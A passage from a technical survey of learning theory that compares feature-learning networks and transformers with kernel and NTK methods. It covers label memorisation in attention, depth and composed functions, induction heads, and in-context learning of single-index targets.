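|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training did not improve on uniform attention in any of these cases. The theorem shows that attention can memorise wrong labels without losing the class signal.

Sakamoto and Sato also retrained the last attention layer of pretrained image and text models with 10% of the labels flipped. On the news-topic dataset AG-news, the layer fit all its training labels, and test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed near 95%.

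### Vision transformers with unlimited data

Li and colleagues proved an earlier generalisation theorem for vision transformers in 2023, using a similar model of relevant and irrelevant tokens. According to Jiang and colleagues, the proof uses hinge loss and a special initialisation, and does not cover harmful overfitting.

Jelassi and colleagues (2022) studied how a vision transformer learns which patches of an image belong together. In their model, the patches form fixed groups, and patches in the same group share characteristics. They proved that a one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on position can recover this spatial structure, according to *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

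Zhang and colleagues extend this kind of result to targets of the form

f*(X) = σ(V*XS*),

where the columns of X are the patches, S* averages fixed groups of them, V* is a fixed matrix and σ here is the identity, ReLU or leaky ReLU. The class includes a convolutional layer with average pooling and the selection of tokens at fixed positions. The transformer again uses position-only attention. On Gaussian inputs, its loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of exactly order 1/T after T gradient steps. The theorem has no SNR threshold, because training uses the exact average loss over the distribution and there is no finite sample to memorise.

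When σ is the identity, the target is linear in X, so ordinary linear regression can learn it too. Position-only attention might need fewer samples, since it has far fewer weights than a general linear map, but a theorem about the exact average loss cannot show this.

Fresh data also removes the threshold in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026), where a query vector trained without labels converges to the signal direction, up to sign.

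### Noise that adds up across patches

A linear predictor succeeds in the patch model because the noise has no component along μ. Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021), in *Local Signal Adaptivity*, keep that component and spread the noise over many patches. An input has k + 1 patches. One patch, which can be in any position, is yw*, where w* is an unknown unit vector. The other k are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = log k/√k in every direction.

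A predictor that adds up the inner products w*·xᵢ gets a signal of ±1 and noise with standard deviation σ√k = log k. At k = 10,000 the noise is 9.2, so the predictor is right only 54% of the time, even with the correct w*. Each noise patch's inner product is typically about 0.09 in size. If the predictor sets every value between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero before adding them, fewer than one input in a thousand has any noise left.

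Karp and colleagues' network has one filter w and a bias b, and computes

f = Σᵢ [ReLU(w·xᵢ + b) − ReLU(−w·xᵢ + b)].

At b = 0, this is the linear predictor. A negative b sets responses smaller than |b| to zero and shrinks the rest. Training starts from small random w and b = 0, and the learning rate for b is k times smaller than for w. The signal patch pushes w towards w* with a force of order one, while the noise patches pull it back with a force of at most order |w·w*|·log³k. The overlap w·w* therefore grows until it is of order 1/log³k, which is enough for the rest of the proof. For large enough k, stochastic gradient descent reaches an error of at most 1% with a polynomial number of samples and steps.

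For the same task, Karp and colleagues proved that the finite-width NTK of the convolutional network needs a larger model, with more features. This lower bound holds at σ² = 1/d, where the signal has the same length as a typical noise patch, so the SNR in this section's formula is exactly 1. Like the counting bound for parity, this result limits what the features can represent, but it applies to the sign of the output as well as to a squared or hinge loss.

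The bound covers one particular family of fixed features. No bound covering every such family could be exponential in k, because a fixed-feature predictor of polynomial size can represent a good classifier. One example is Σᵢ (w*·xᵢ)³, which is linear in the cubic monomials of a patch, summed over patches. Its signal is ±1 and its noise has standard deviation σ³√(15k), which is 0.30 at k = 10,000, so its sign is wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand. With σ² = 1/d, d is about 118, and there are about 280,000 such monomials, while the trained network needs only 119 weights.

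Karp and colleagues leave open whether the infinite-width NTK also needs more samples than the network. In experiments, they placed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on noisy backgrounds. As the noise grew, the convolutional network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while its NTK's accuracy dropped notably.

### Classes with the same average

A kernel also has difficulty when the average input is the same for both classes. In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) study inputs drawn from four Gaussian clouds whose centres form a square around the origin. Diagonally opposite clouds have the same label, so no linear predictor does better than chance. The square lies in one plane of a d-dimensional space, and every coordinate has noise of standard deviation σ.

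Let r be the distance from the origin to a centre, divided by σ. Refinetti and colleagues call r the signal-to-noise ratio; by the formula used for patches, the SNR is r/√d. An oracle that knows the centres has an error of

½(1 − erf(r/2)²).

| r | Oracle's error | Kernel's error, N proportional to d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | approaches 50% |
| 1 | 36% | approaches 50% |
| 3 | 3.3% | approaches 50% |
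| 5 | 0.04% | approaches 50% |

For any fixed r, they found that a two-layer ReLU network with four neurons comes close to the oracle when N is proportional to d. Random features and kernels based on distances or angles need N of order d² to beat chance. In terms of the SNR, N·SNR² must be of order one for the network, and N·SNR⁴ for the kernels. The gap is small at r = 0.5, where even the oracle does little better than chance, and large at r = 3.

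Kernels fail here because the centres are too close together relative to the total length of the noise. Moving from one centre to another shifts the input of a random feature by only about 1/√d. The feature's first-order response is linear, and a linear map leaves the four clouds in the same arrangement. The useful second-order response is about 1/d. Combining P independent features strengthens it by a factor of about √P, so it stands out only when P is of order d².

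The task is easier for random features when the clouds are farther apart. With plenty of data, they start to beat chance at about P = d²/r⁴, or 1.2 million features for d = 10,000 and r = 3. Refinetti and colleagues extend this formula to limited data by replacing P with the smaller of P and the sample size N. With N proportional to d, the kernels should therefore fail until r reaches about d^(1/4), which is 10 at d = 10,000. When r grows as √d, which keeps the SNR constant, random features classify perfectly in the limit, as the network does.

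Refinetti and colleagues derived these results with methods from statistical physics and did not attempt a formal proof. They trained the network on a fresh sample at each step and tracked it with differential equations. The equations start from weights that already overlap with the centres, so the count of order d samples does not include those needed to find that overlap. In simulations, some networks with four neurons did not reach the good solution. Adding neurons made success more likely but did not lower the final error.

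## Composed functions: what depth adds

The separations so far needed only one trained hidden layer or a single attention head. A deeper network can also learn composed functions in stages, with one layer computing an intermediate quantity and the next computing the answer from it. A kernel has to learn the whole composed function without this intermediate step. In most of the known theorems, training finds the intermediate quantity because the labels also contain more direct information about it.

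### A parity with hints

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied targets of the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F is a simple function, G is a more complicated one and α is small. Their learner is a residual network with two hidden ReLU layers, in which a skip connection adds the first layer's result to the second's.

Their hard example is a version of k-parity. The input is d uniformly random bits, k of which are hidden among the rest, and the target has k outputs. Output j is the jth hidden bit plus α times the product of all k hidden bits. The product alone would give gradient descent almost no signal, but each hidden bit also correlates strongly with one of the outputs, so the first layer can find the bits. The second layer then has to learn a function of only k numbers.

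For fixed k, the network needs about d/α⁸ samples to reach an error of order α⁴, up to logarithms. For α = d^(−0.1), this means d^1.8 samples for an error of α^3.9. Any kernel given at most C(d, k)/1,000 samples has an error above α²/16 on at least 99% of the targets. The same bound holds for linear regression on at most that many features fixed in advance. A kernel can therefore learn the hidden bits but not their product. For α = d^(−0.1), the network's error of α^3.9 is below the kernel bound of α²/16 only when d exceeds about two million.

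This result separates the residual network from kernels, but Allen-Zhu and Li say they have no theorem separating it from ordinary networks with two or three layers. In the proof, few ReLU neurons switch on or off during training, so each layer by itself behaves almost like a fixed-feature predictor. The network leaves the kernel regime because the second layer acts on what the first has learned. In a later paper, they note that applying a kernel method twice could simulate the result.

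In simulations with 30 input bits, where F was a set of two-bit products, the composite part became practically impossible to learn once α made it larger than the simple part.

### Lower layers that improve later

The network's error stops at α⁴ because the first layer learns F only up to an error of order α. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, showed that training the layers together can remove this error. Their example is the target

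x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, a lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and a higher layer would use it to build the squared term. But a lower layer trained alone fits the best degree-four polynomial to the whole target. For standard Gaussian inputs, that polynomial contains 1.2x₁²x₃², although x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ does not depend on x₃. The extra term comes from the 0.2x₁⁴x₃² in the expanded square. Once a higher layer accounts for the square, the extra term no longer reduces the remaining error, and the lower layer drops it.

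The theorem covers targets that are networks of L layers with activation z². Each layer doubles the degree, so the target is a polynomial of degree 2^L. Layer ℓ contributes to the output with weight α_ℓ, and these weights must fall sharply from one layer to the next. A wider network of the same form learns such targets to any error ε with time and samples polynomial in d/ε. Any kernel method needs d^Ω(2^L) samples or time, even for an error as large as d^(−0.01). The same lower bound also holds for linear regression on prescribed features and for two-layer networks with activations of degree 2^L.

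Allen-Zhu and Li also quantify the correction. After the first ℓ layers have trained well together, the features of a lower layer ℓ′ have an error of order α_(ℓ+1)/α_ℓ′. For example, if the weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the error in the lowest layer falls from order 0.1 to order 0.01 once the next layer has trained with it.

The theorem's conditions are far from the sizes used in practice. L must grow more slowly than log log d. In the simplest version of the theorem, the target can have two neurons in its second layer only if d is at least 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴. The algorithm also adds layers in stages and uses a matrix decomposition to start each one, although earlier layers keep training. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that training layers one at a time would fail, but their lower bounds do not cover that method.

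Their experiments support the argument. They trained the first seven convolutional layers of a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, froze some of them, and then trained everything else.

| Layers frozen after the first stage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| first seven | 70.6% |
| first five | 74.5% |
| first three | 78.1% |
| first one | 80.0% |
| none, with all layers trained together | 79.4% |

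The correction is small. The early layers' weights before and after it have a correlation of about 0.96, compared with about 0.05 between the trained weights and the random initial weights.

### A nonlinear feature in one step

In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) proved an advantage for three-layer networks over two-layer ones, with much less training. They freeze the first layer at its random initialization, train the second for one gradient step from zero, and then train the output weights on fresh data.

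In the one-step theory for two-layer networks, the step gives each neuron access to (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·x), which is linear in x. Here the second layer sees the random features of x instead of x itself, so the corresponding quantity is

(1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ K(x, xⱼ),

where K is the kernel of the random features. This is a smoothed version of the target. With rotation-invariant inputs, K shrinks the part of the target of degree k by a factor of at least about d^k, because it divides a bounded total strength equally among roughly d^k independent polynomials. What remains is mostly the lowest-degree part.

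Suppose the target is g(xᵀAx), where A is an unknown d × d matrix. If the first layer's activation has no constant or linear term, the learned feature is approximately xᵀAx, and the output layer can fit g. This takes about d² samples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the degree p of g. As in the one-step theory, g needs a linear part for the gradient step to learn the feature.

Nichani and colleagues rely on an earlier bound by Ghorbani and colleagues, under which kernels need about d^(2p) samples to learn a polynomial of degree 2p. At d = 100 and p = 3, that is 10¹² samples instead of 10⁴. They also prove that, for a suitable A, the three-layer network learns ReLU(xᵀAx) from polynomially many samples, while a two-layer network needs superpolynomial width or weights to approximate it comparably well. The extra layer's weights stay random, so this advantage comes from having another nonlinear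 layer, not from training it.

### Folding a triangle wave

These results depend on high-dimensional inputs. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, isolate depth by using inputs on a circle, where only one number varies. Their example repeats the function

τ(z) = 2 ReLU(z) − 4 ReLU(z − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second. It folds the interval in two, so 0.3 and 0.7 both go to 0.6. Applying τ again runs through the whole triangle once on the way up and once on the way down, which doubles the number of peaks. Each application needs two neurons, described by six numbers.

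| Applications of τ, L | Numbers needed | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 8 | 48 | 128 |
| 12 | 72 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 120 | 524,288 |

Such a target is hard for NTK regression to learn because of its high frequency. On the circle, the kernel's eigenfunctions are sine waves, and the eigenvalue at frequency k is of order D²/k² for a network of depth D. Adding depth multiplies the eigenvalues by a common factor without changing how fast they decay with k, so it doesn't make the kernel better at high frequencies relative to low ones. For depths 2 to 10, Ganguli and Constantinescu measured log-log slopes between −1.98 and −1.99.

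The paper uses two measures of a target's complexity. Fourier complexity measures the target's high-frequency content and controls how many samples NTK regression needs. Architectural complexity depends on the depth, width and weight size of a network that computes the target, and controls how many samples the best-fitting network needs. For the folded wave, the paper gives a lower bound of order 4^L samples for NTK regression and an upper bound of order L⁴ for networks, up to logarithms and at a fixed accuracy. The noise level in the network bound grows with the allowed weight size.

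The 4^L figure is too high. NTK regression on a circle is close to joining neighbouring data points with straight lines, so without noise a fixed number of samples per peak is enough to trace the wave. With a fixed level of noise, standard rates for kernel ridge regression also give about 2^L samples, because the regression has to estimate only frequencies up to about 2^L. The proof's lower bound grows with the squared kernel norm of the target, but its two-hypothesis argument does not produce that factor. The gap is still exponential, because a kernel that favours smooth functions cannot recover the wave from far fewer samples than it has peaks.

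The upper bound applies to the network that fits the data best, whether or not gradient descent can find it. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried many architectures and optimisers, but for L of 5 or more, every run ended with a test error of about 1/12, the error of always predicting the mean.

This is probably because waves with different numbers of folds are uncorrelated on the circle. The wave with L folds contains only frequencies that are odd multiples of 2^L, so two such waves have no frequencies in common apart from their constant mean. A network that has learned the first four folds has therefore made no progress on predicting the fifth. In Allen-Zhu and Li's targets, by contrast, each layer adds its own term to the label, so learning a lower layer already reduces the error.

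To show a gap in training, Ganguli and Constantinescu switched to parity. With 30 bits, four of them relevant, and 10,000 examples, an ordinary network reached an error of 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the NTK's error stayed at about 1. But that network had only one hidden layer, so the experiment does not test what depth adds. On smooth waves with few oscillations, the NTK matched or outperformed the network once there was enough data.

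### Two attention layers that find a hidden graph

The induction head is the best-understood composition of two layers in transformers. The first attention layer copies each token to the next position. The second finds the positions where the copied token matches the current token and uses the tokens at those positions as its prediction.

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proved that training builds a more general version of this circuit. In the paper's task, a fixed hidden graph gives each position at most one earlier position as its parent. Each sequence has new random transition probabilities, which determine how a token depends on its parent's token. To predict the token after the last one, the model has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence, which requires learning the graph. If every position's parent is the previous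 position, the solution is an induction head.

The gradient of the first attention layer contains this information. For each pair of positions, it measures how strongly their tokens depend on each other, in terms of χ²-mutual information. Passing through an intermediate token can only weaken the dependence, so the largest gradient entries identify the parents. For example, in a two-symbol chain that repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.8, neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.6. For two equally common symbols, the χ²-mutual information is the square of the correlation, or 0.36. Two steps apart, the correlation falls to 0.36 and the χ²-mutual information to 0.13.

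Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer makes the first layer attend to the parents in the graph and drives the loss towards zero, provided the sequence is much longer than the alphabet. For positions with several parents, they give a construction with several heads and find it in experiments, but the training theorem does not cover that case. The theorem also includes no lower bound for kernels, so it does not show that a fixed-feature method would fail.

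### Why the circuit appears suddenly

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) follows the training of a two-layer transformer with two outputs. One is trained to copy the token two places before the last, which is a 4-gram rule because it predicts the next token from only the last three. The other is trained to reproduce an induction head, which is more complex.

Under gradient flow, training has four phases. The model partly learns the 4-gram rule, makes little progress on the induction head for a while, then learns it abruptly, and finally converges on both. Wang and colleagues call the 4-gram rule "lazy" and the induction head "rich", but these labels refer to how much of the context the model uses and do not imply that the first phase follows the NTK. The analysis does not include a kernel lower bound.

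The delay arises partly because the induction head depends on products of more parameters. Suppose, for example, that three equal weights start at 0.01 and the output is their product. While the error is still close to 1, each weight grows at a rate equal to its square. After 90 units of time, the weights have reached 0.1 and the product is only 0.001. Eight units later, the product is 0.125. A single weight under the same error would reach order one in about one unit of time. The relative size of the two parts of the target also affects the length of the delay.

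Abrupt learning can also occur in a single attention layer. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied only the copying step in such a layer. They varied the amount of data instead of the training time, and analysed the Bayesian posterior over attention patterns, the distribution that combines the random prior with the data. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumped from nearly uniform to copying at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, the layer first learned to attend to all tokens equally, then shifted gradually towards copying. Models trained with Adam showed the same difference.

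## Single-index tasks learned in context

An induction head uses its context to predict one token. A model can also use its context to infer a whole function. Suppose a prompt contains n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a query x₀, with labels

yᵢ = g(β·xᵢ),

and each prompt has its own unit vector β. The model has to predict g(β·x₀). Pretraining on many other prompts sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the model has to find β from the n examples.

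Such a model can learn features in two ways. During pretraining, its weights can pick up what the prompts have in common, such as the function g or a subspace that contains all the directions. The weights can't store a direction that changes with every prompt, but a forward pass can estimate β from the examples and compute something close to β·x₀. Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) call this second ability "inference-time feature learning" in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*. The term describes what a trained model computes and does not indicate whether the model's NTK changed during pretraining.

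### Nonlinearity before or after attention

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two one-layer models on this task, both with linear attention, which omits the softmax. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, so β·x is nearly a standard Gaussian. The labels have mean zero and variance one.

The *kernel learner* applies a fixed nonlinear map h to every input, followed by attention:

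ŷ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ W h(x₀).

Training changes only the matrix W. The entries of h(x) are spherical harmonics (orthonormal polynomials on the sphere) of a few chosen degrees, with about dᵏ/k! entries at each chosen degree k.

The *feature learner* applies attention to the raw inputs and then a trained function s of one variable:

u = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x₀, ŷ = s(u).

Its training has two stages. The first keeps s fixed, for instance at s(u) = u, and fits W by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The second freezes W and fits s on fresh prompts. Since s has only one input, 1,024 prompts were enough for this stage in the experiments.

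If W is the identity, u is the inner product of x₀ with v = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. This is the vector that dominated the first gradient step in the two-layer networks of Ba and colleagues, except that here attention computes it in the forward pass. As in that setting, the squared cosine between v and β depends on the linear part of g, c₁ = E[z g(z)], and is about

r = c₁² / (c₁² + d/n).

So u is a noisy multiple of β·x₀, and s can turn it into an estimate of g(β·x₀).

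The function s is essential for nonlinear targets. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, derived the error of linear attention without s. This model learns only the linear part of g, and the rest acts as additional label noise, which neither more pretraining data nor more varied tasks can remove. If c₁ = 0, prompt length does not affect the error. The feature learner has the same weakness, because v then has no systematic component along β. Gu and colleagues therefore assume that c₁ is nonzero.

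The names "kernel" and "feature" refer to the architectures, not to the training regime. With s(u) = u, the output of either model is linear in W, so both fit their attention by regression on fixed features of the prompt. The kernel learner is also not the NTK of a transformer, because h is an embedding rather than a gradient. Gu and colleagues chose this embedding for convenience and applied trained attention to it.

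### How many examples a prompt needs

Let c_k be the coefficient of g on the degree-k Hermite polynomial, scaled to have variance one, so that the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Let D_k be the number of spherical harmonics of degree k. When prompts have the same length in pretraining and in use, the theorem of Gu and colleagues implies that the degree-k part of the target contributes an error of

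- c_k² / (1 + c_k² n/D_k) for the kernel learner, if h includes degree k,
- c_k² (1 − rᵏ) for the feature learner.

The kernel learner estimates D_k separate coefficients from the prompt, so it needs n of order dᵏ, as kernels did when they learned a single target from data. The feature learner estimates only the d coordinates of β, and every degree improves as r rises, so it has one transition, at n of order d. With d = 100 and k = 3, ignoring constants, the kernel learner needs 10⁶ examples and the feature learner needs about 100.

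The table applies these formulas to a target with half its variance in the linear part and half in the cubic part, again at d = 100. The exact D₃ is 171,600. Predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.0004 |

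At n = d, the feature learner has only begun to learn and is barely better than the kernel learner. By 10,000 examples, the feature learner has nearly finished learning, while the kernel learner has learned the linear part and almost none of the cubic part.

Gu and colleagues proved these formulas for an idealised form of pretraining with unlimited prompts, noiseless labels, a new direction for each prompt, and the best possible W and s. The formulas become exact only in the limit of large d, but they agreed closely with experiments at d = 16 on a target with a linear and a quadratic part.

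In this idealised setting, no direction is special, so the best W for the feature learner is a multiple of the identity. Freezing W at the identity and fitting only s would give the same error. If s is a polynomial, the result is a predictor whose fixed features are powers of u. The theorem therefore separates two architectures and doesn't show that attention has to be trained. The feature learner has an advantage because its structure, unlike the kernel learner's, assumes that the label depends on a single direction.

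The feature learner is also sensitive to prompt length, because s is tuned to the amount of noise in u at the training length. A longer prompt at inference always helps the kernel learner but need not help the feature learner. A prompt much shorter than those used in training can raise the feature learner's error above the kernel learner's. This happens, for example, when the target is three quarters linear and one quarter quadratic by variance and both models are trained on prompts of 32d examples. In the limit of large d, the formulas give the feature learner an error of 2.05 on prompts of d examples, compared with 1.17 for the kernel learner. A feature learner trained on prompts of d examples would have an error of 0.63.

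### Where the kernel learner wins

A model pretrained on a limited number of directions can do well on those directions and badly on new ones. Gu and colleagues tested this with the same quadratic target, d = 32, a pool of only 24 directions and prompts of 1,024 examples. The map h contained all 559 harmonics of degrees one and two, enough to represent the target exactly.

| Pretraining prompts | Test directions | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
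|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | seen | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | seen | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1,200,000 | new | 0.657 | 0.354 |
| unlimited (calculated) | seen | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| unlimited (calculated) | new | 0.671 | 0.357 |

The feature learner needs fewer pretraining prompts because its W has 1,024 entries, while the kernel learner's has 312,481. Each model's error peaks when the number of prompts is close to the number of entries in its W. Near its peak, the feature learner can do worse than the kernel learner even on new directions.

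With ample pretraining, the kernel learner wins on the directions it has seen. Its trained attention ignores everything outside the span of the 24 pretraining tasks, so it has only 24 numbers to estimate from the prompt, and it can use both the linear and the quadratic part of the labels to do so. The feature learner's attention is restricted in a similar way, but it uses only the linear part. For a pool of M directions and long prompts, the leading error on seen directions is

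M/n for the kernel learner and (5/3)·min(M, d)/n for the feature learner.

The kernel learner therefore does better on seen directions if M is below 5d/3. At d = 24 the threshold is 40, and in simulations the crossover fell between pool sizes of 24 and 48. The same restriction hurts the kernel learner on new directions, because the 24 tasks span at most 24 of its 559 feature dimensions, compared with 24 of the 32 dimensions the feature learner works in.

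The theorem does not cover finite pools. Gu and colleagues analyzed these with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and assumed that certain quantities behave like Gaussians. They checked the predictions against simulations, with one training run per setting. The predicted errors matched the simulated ones well, but the measured properties of W deviated visibly from the predictions near the kernel learner's peak.

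### When the directions share a subspace

If the directions are spread uniformly over the whole sphere, pretraining gives no information about the next one. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, studied a case where it does, because all directions lie in an unknown subspace of dimension r, with r at most of order √d. The function g can also change from prompt to prompt, but it is always a polynomial of degree at most P with no Hermite component below degree Q, where Q is at least 2.

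Oko and colleagues' model has a trained ReLU layer followed by linear attention. Pretraining takes one gradient step on the ReLU layer, which aligns its neurons with the subspace, and then fits the attention matrix by penalised least squares. They proved that this works with a number of pretraining prompts of order d^Θ(Q) and a test prompt of r^Θ(P) examples, where Θ hides constant factors in the exponent. Apart from logarithmic factors, the test prompt's length doesn't depend on d.

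They compare this with methods that see only the test prompt:

- kernel methods need about d^P examples,
- correlational methods, which use the labels only through averages of y·φ(x) for chosen functions φ, need d^Θ(Q),
- any method needs at least order d, because β has d unknown coordinates.

A pretrained model can succeed with fewer than d examples because it has already learned the subspace. But the explicit error bound is small only if the prompt has more than about r^(4P) examples. For cubic targets and r = 2, that is 4,096 examples even ignoring constants, so the theorem can guarantee an advantage only when d is larger than that.

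Experiments with a 12-layer GPT-2 model showed the same independence from d at much smaller sizes. With r = 8, the model's error curves for d = 16, 32 and 64 were nearly identical, while raising r at fixed d increased the number of examples it needed.

The features in this result come from pretraining. Once the model has learned the subspace, it treats each prompt much as a kernel method in r dimensions would, and the power of r still grows with the degree P. Oko and colleagues point this out and leave open whether a transformer can also learn features in context.

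### What softmax does to the labels

Nishikawa and colleagues showed that it can, by putting softmax attention on the raw inputs and a ReLU network after it. In their setting, g is the same in every prompt. Pretraining takes one gradient step on the attention matrix Γ and then fits the output weights by ridge regression. For the query x₀, attention passes on the number

Σᵢ yᵢ exp(yᵢ/ρ) exp(xᵢᵀΓx₀/ρ) / Σᵢ exp(yᵢ/ρ) exp(xᵢᵀΓx₀/ρ),

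where ρ is the softmax temperature. Each token contains both an input and its label, so the labels enter the attention scores and end up inside an exponential.

The exponential in softmax attention contains every power of the label, including the cube that let a two-layer network find the direction of the target z³ − 3z from a reused batch. Linear attention on the raw inputs averages the labels themselves, so it doesn't get the signal that the cube provides.

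Nishikawa and colleagues proved that the attention output is approximately a constant plus a multiple of (β·x₀)^q. Here q is the *generative exponent*, the smallest information exponent that g can have after transforming the labels. Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, cite a proof that for polynomials q is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise. The prompt needs r^Θ(q) examples, so the power of r no longer grows with the degree.

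| Model | Before attention | Attention | After attention | Examples needed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, kernel learner | fixed harmonics | linear | nothing | order dᵏ for degree k |
| Gu and colleagues, feature learner | nothing | linear | trained function of one variable | order d, if c₁ ≠ 0 |
| Oko and colleagues | trained ReLU layer | linear | nothing | r^Θ(P) |
| Nishikawa and colleagues | nothing | softmax | trained ReLU network | r^Θ(q), with q at most 2 |

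Nishikawa and colleagues also compare their bound with the prompt-only limits, which are d^Θ(P) for kernels and d^Θ(Q) for correlational methods when g has degree P and information exponent Q. When r is small, part of the advantage comes from knowing the subspace. The comparison is fairer when r = d, which the theorem allows, because pretraining then can't narrow down the direction. Because the constants in the exponents are unspecified, the bounds guarantee an advantage in that case only for targets of high enough degree or information exponent.

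Nishikawa and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on the target z³ − 3z and measured how many examples it needed in the prompt to reach a given error. The number grew roughly as d^1.13 to d^1.16, compared with limits of d³ for kernels and d^1.5 for correlational methods.

A model can also transform the labels with a gate instead of softmax. Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, proved a comparable result for a simplified version of Mamba, a recurrent model without softmax attention. Mamba multiplies each example by a gate, which in their construction is a sigmoid function of the label. The rest of the layer is linear attention, so the gate has to supply the nonlinear transformation.

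Kuwataka and Suzuki note that the softmax mechanism also puts powers of β·x₀ above q into the attention output. These are small in high dimensions, but at a fixed dimension they leave a bias that even an unlimited prompt does not remove. Kuwataka and Suzuki avoid this bias by training on the test prompt itself. Their method adds a trainable rank-one term to Γ, uses it to estimate β, and refits the ReLU network on the remaining examples. For a long enough prompt, they proved an error of order √(r^1.5/n) + 1/√m above the noise level, up to logarithms, where m is the width of the ReLU network. The function g can then differ from prompt to prompt, but the model is no longer learning purely in context, because its weights change for every prompt.

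## Two tasks where a fixed kernel is enough

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed that kernel regression can infer a linear function from a prompt, with no attention and with each prompt flattened into a list of numbers. *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with random, frozen internal weights can learn rules that carry over to symbols absent from its training data.

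### Memorising tasks or inferring them

The regression task comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Before pretraining, they draw a pool of T task vectors from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian. Each prompt uses one task β from the pool. It contains L examples with labels

yᵢ = β·xᵢ + noise of variance ε²,

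followed by a query x₀, and the model has to predict the query's label y₀. New prompts never run out, but the pool stays the same.

On prompts from the pool, the best possible predictor is the *memorising solution*,

f_mem = Σₜ wₜ βₜ·x₀ / Σₜ wₜ, with wₜ = exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)² / 2ε²).

It averages the tasks in the pool, giving most weight to those that fit the examples. On prompts with new tasks from the same Gaussian, the best predictor is the *generalising solution*, which is ridge regression on the examples:

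f_gen = x₀·(XXᵀ + ε²I)⁻¹Xy,

where the columns of X are the example inputs and y lists their labels.

Suppose that d = 1, the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the examples in a prompt lie exactly on a line of slope 0.5. With ε² = 0.1 and Σᵢ xᵢ² = 1, the memorising solution predicts with a slope of 1.00 and the generalising solution with a slope of 0.45.

The training objective favours the memorising solution, but transformers do not always reach it. Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on prompts of up to 16 examples with d = 8. With few tasks in the pool, the models matched the memorising solution. Extra training data moved the predictions towards that solution when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards the generalising solution when it was above.

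### The generalising solution as a truncation

Turnbull and Simon explain this behaviour with rotation-invariant kernels, which learn polynomials in order of degree, as they did in the results of Ghorbani and colleagues. Here the polynomials are functions of the whole prompt. Since f_mem is the average of y₀ given the prompt, its correlation with any function φ of the prompt is

E[f_mem φ] = E[y₀ φ].

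If φ is a coordinate of x₀, the right-hand side depends only on the mean of the training tasks. If φ is an entry of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ times a coordinate of x₀, the right-hand side depends on the average of a product of two task coordinates, β_aβ_b. Multiplying by another entry of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ raises the degree of φ by two and adds another task coordinate to the product being averaged. Even degrees contribute nothing, because flipping the sign of every number in the prompt flips the sign of the answer.

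| Degree | Typical term | Task statistic that first enters in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ | mean |
| 3 | Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ times x₀ | covariance |
| 5 | two factors of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ times x₀ | skewness (third order) |
| 7 | three factors of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ times x₀ | kurtosis (fourth order) |

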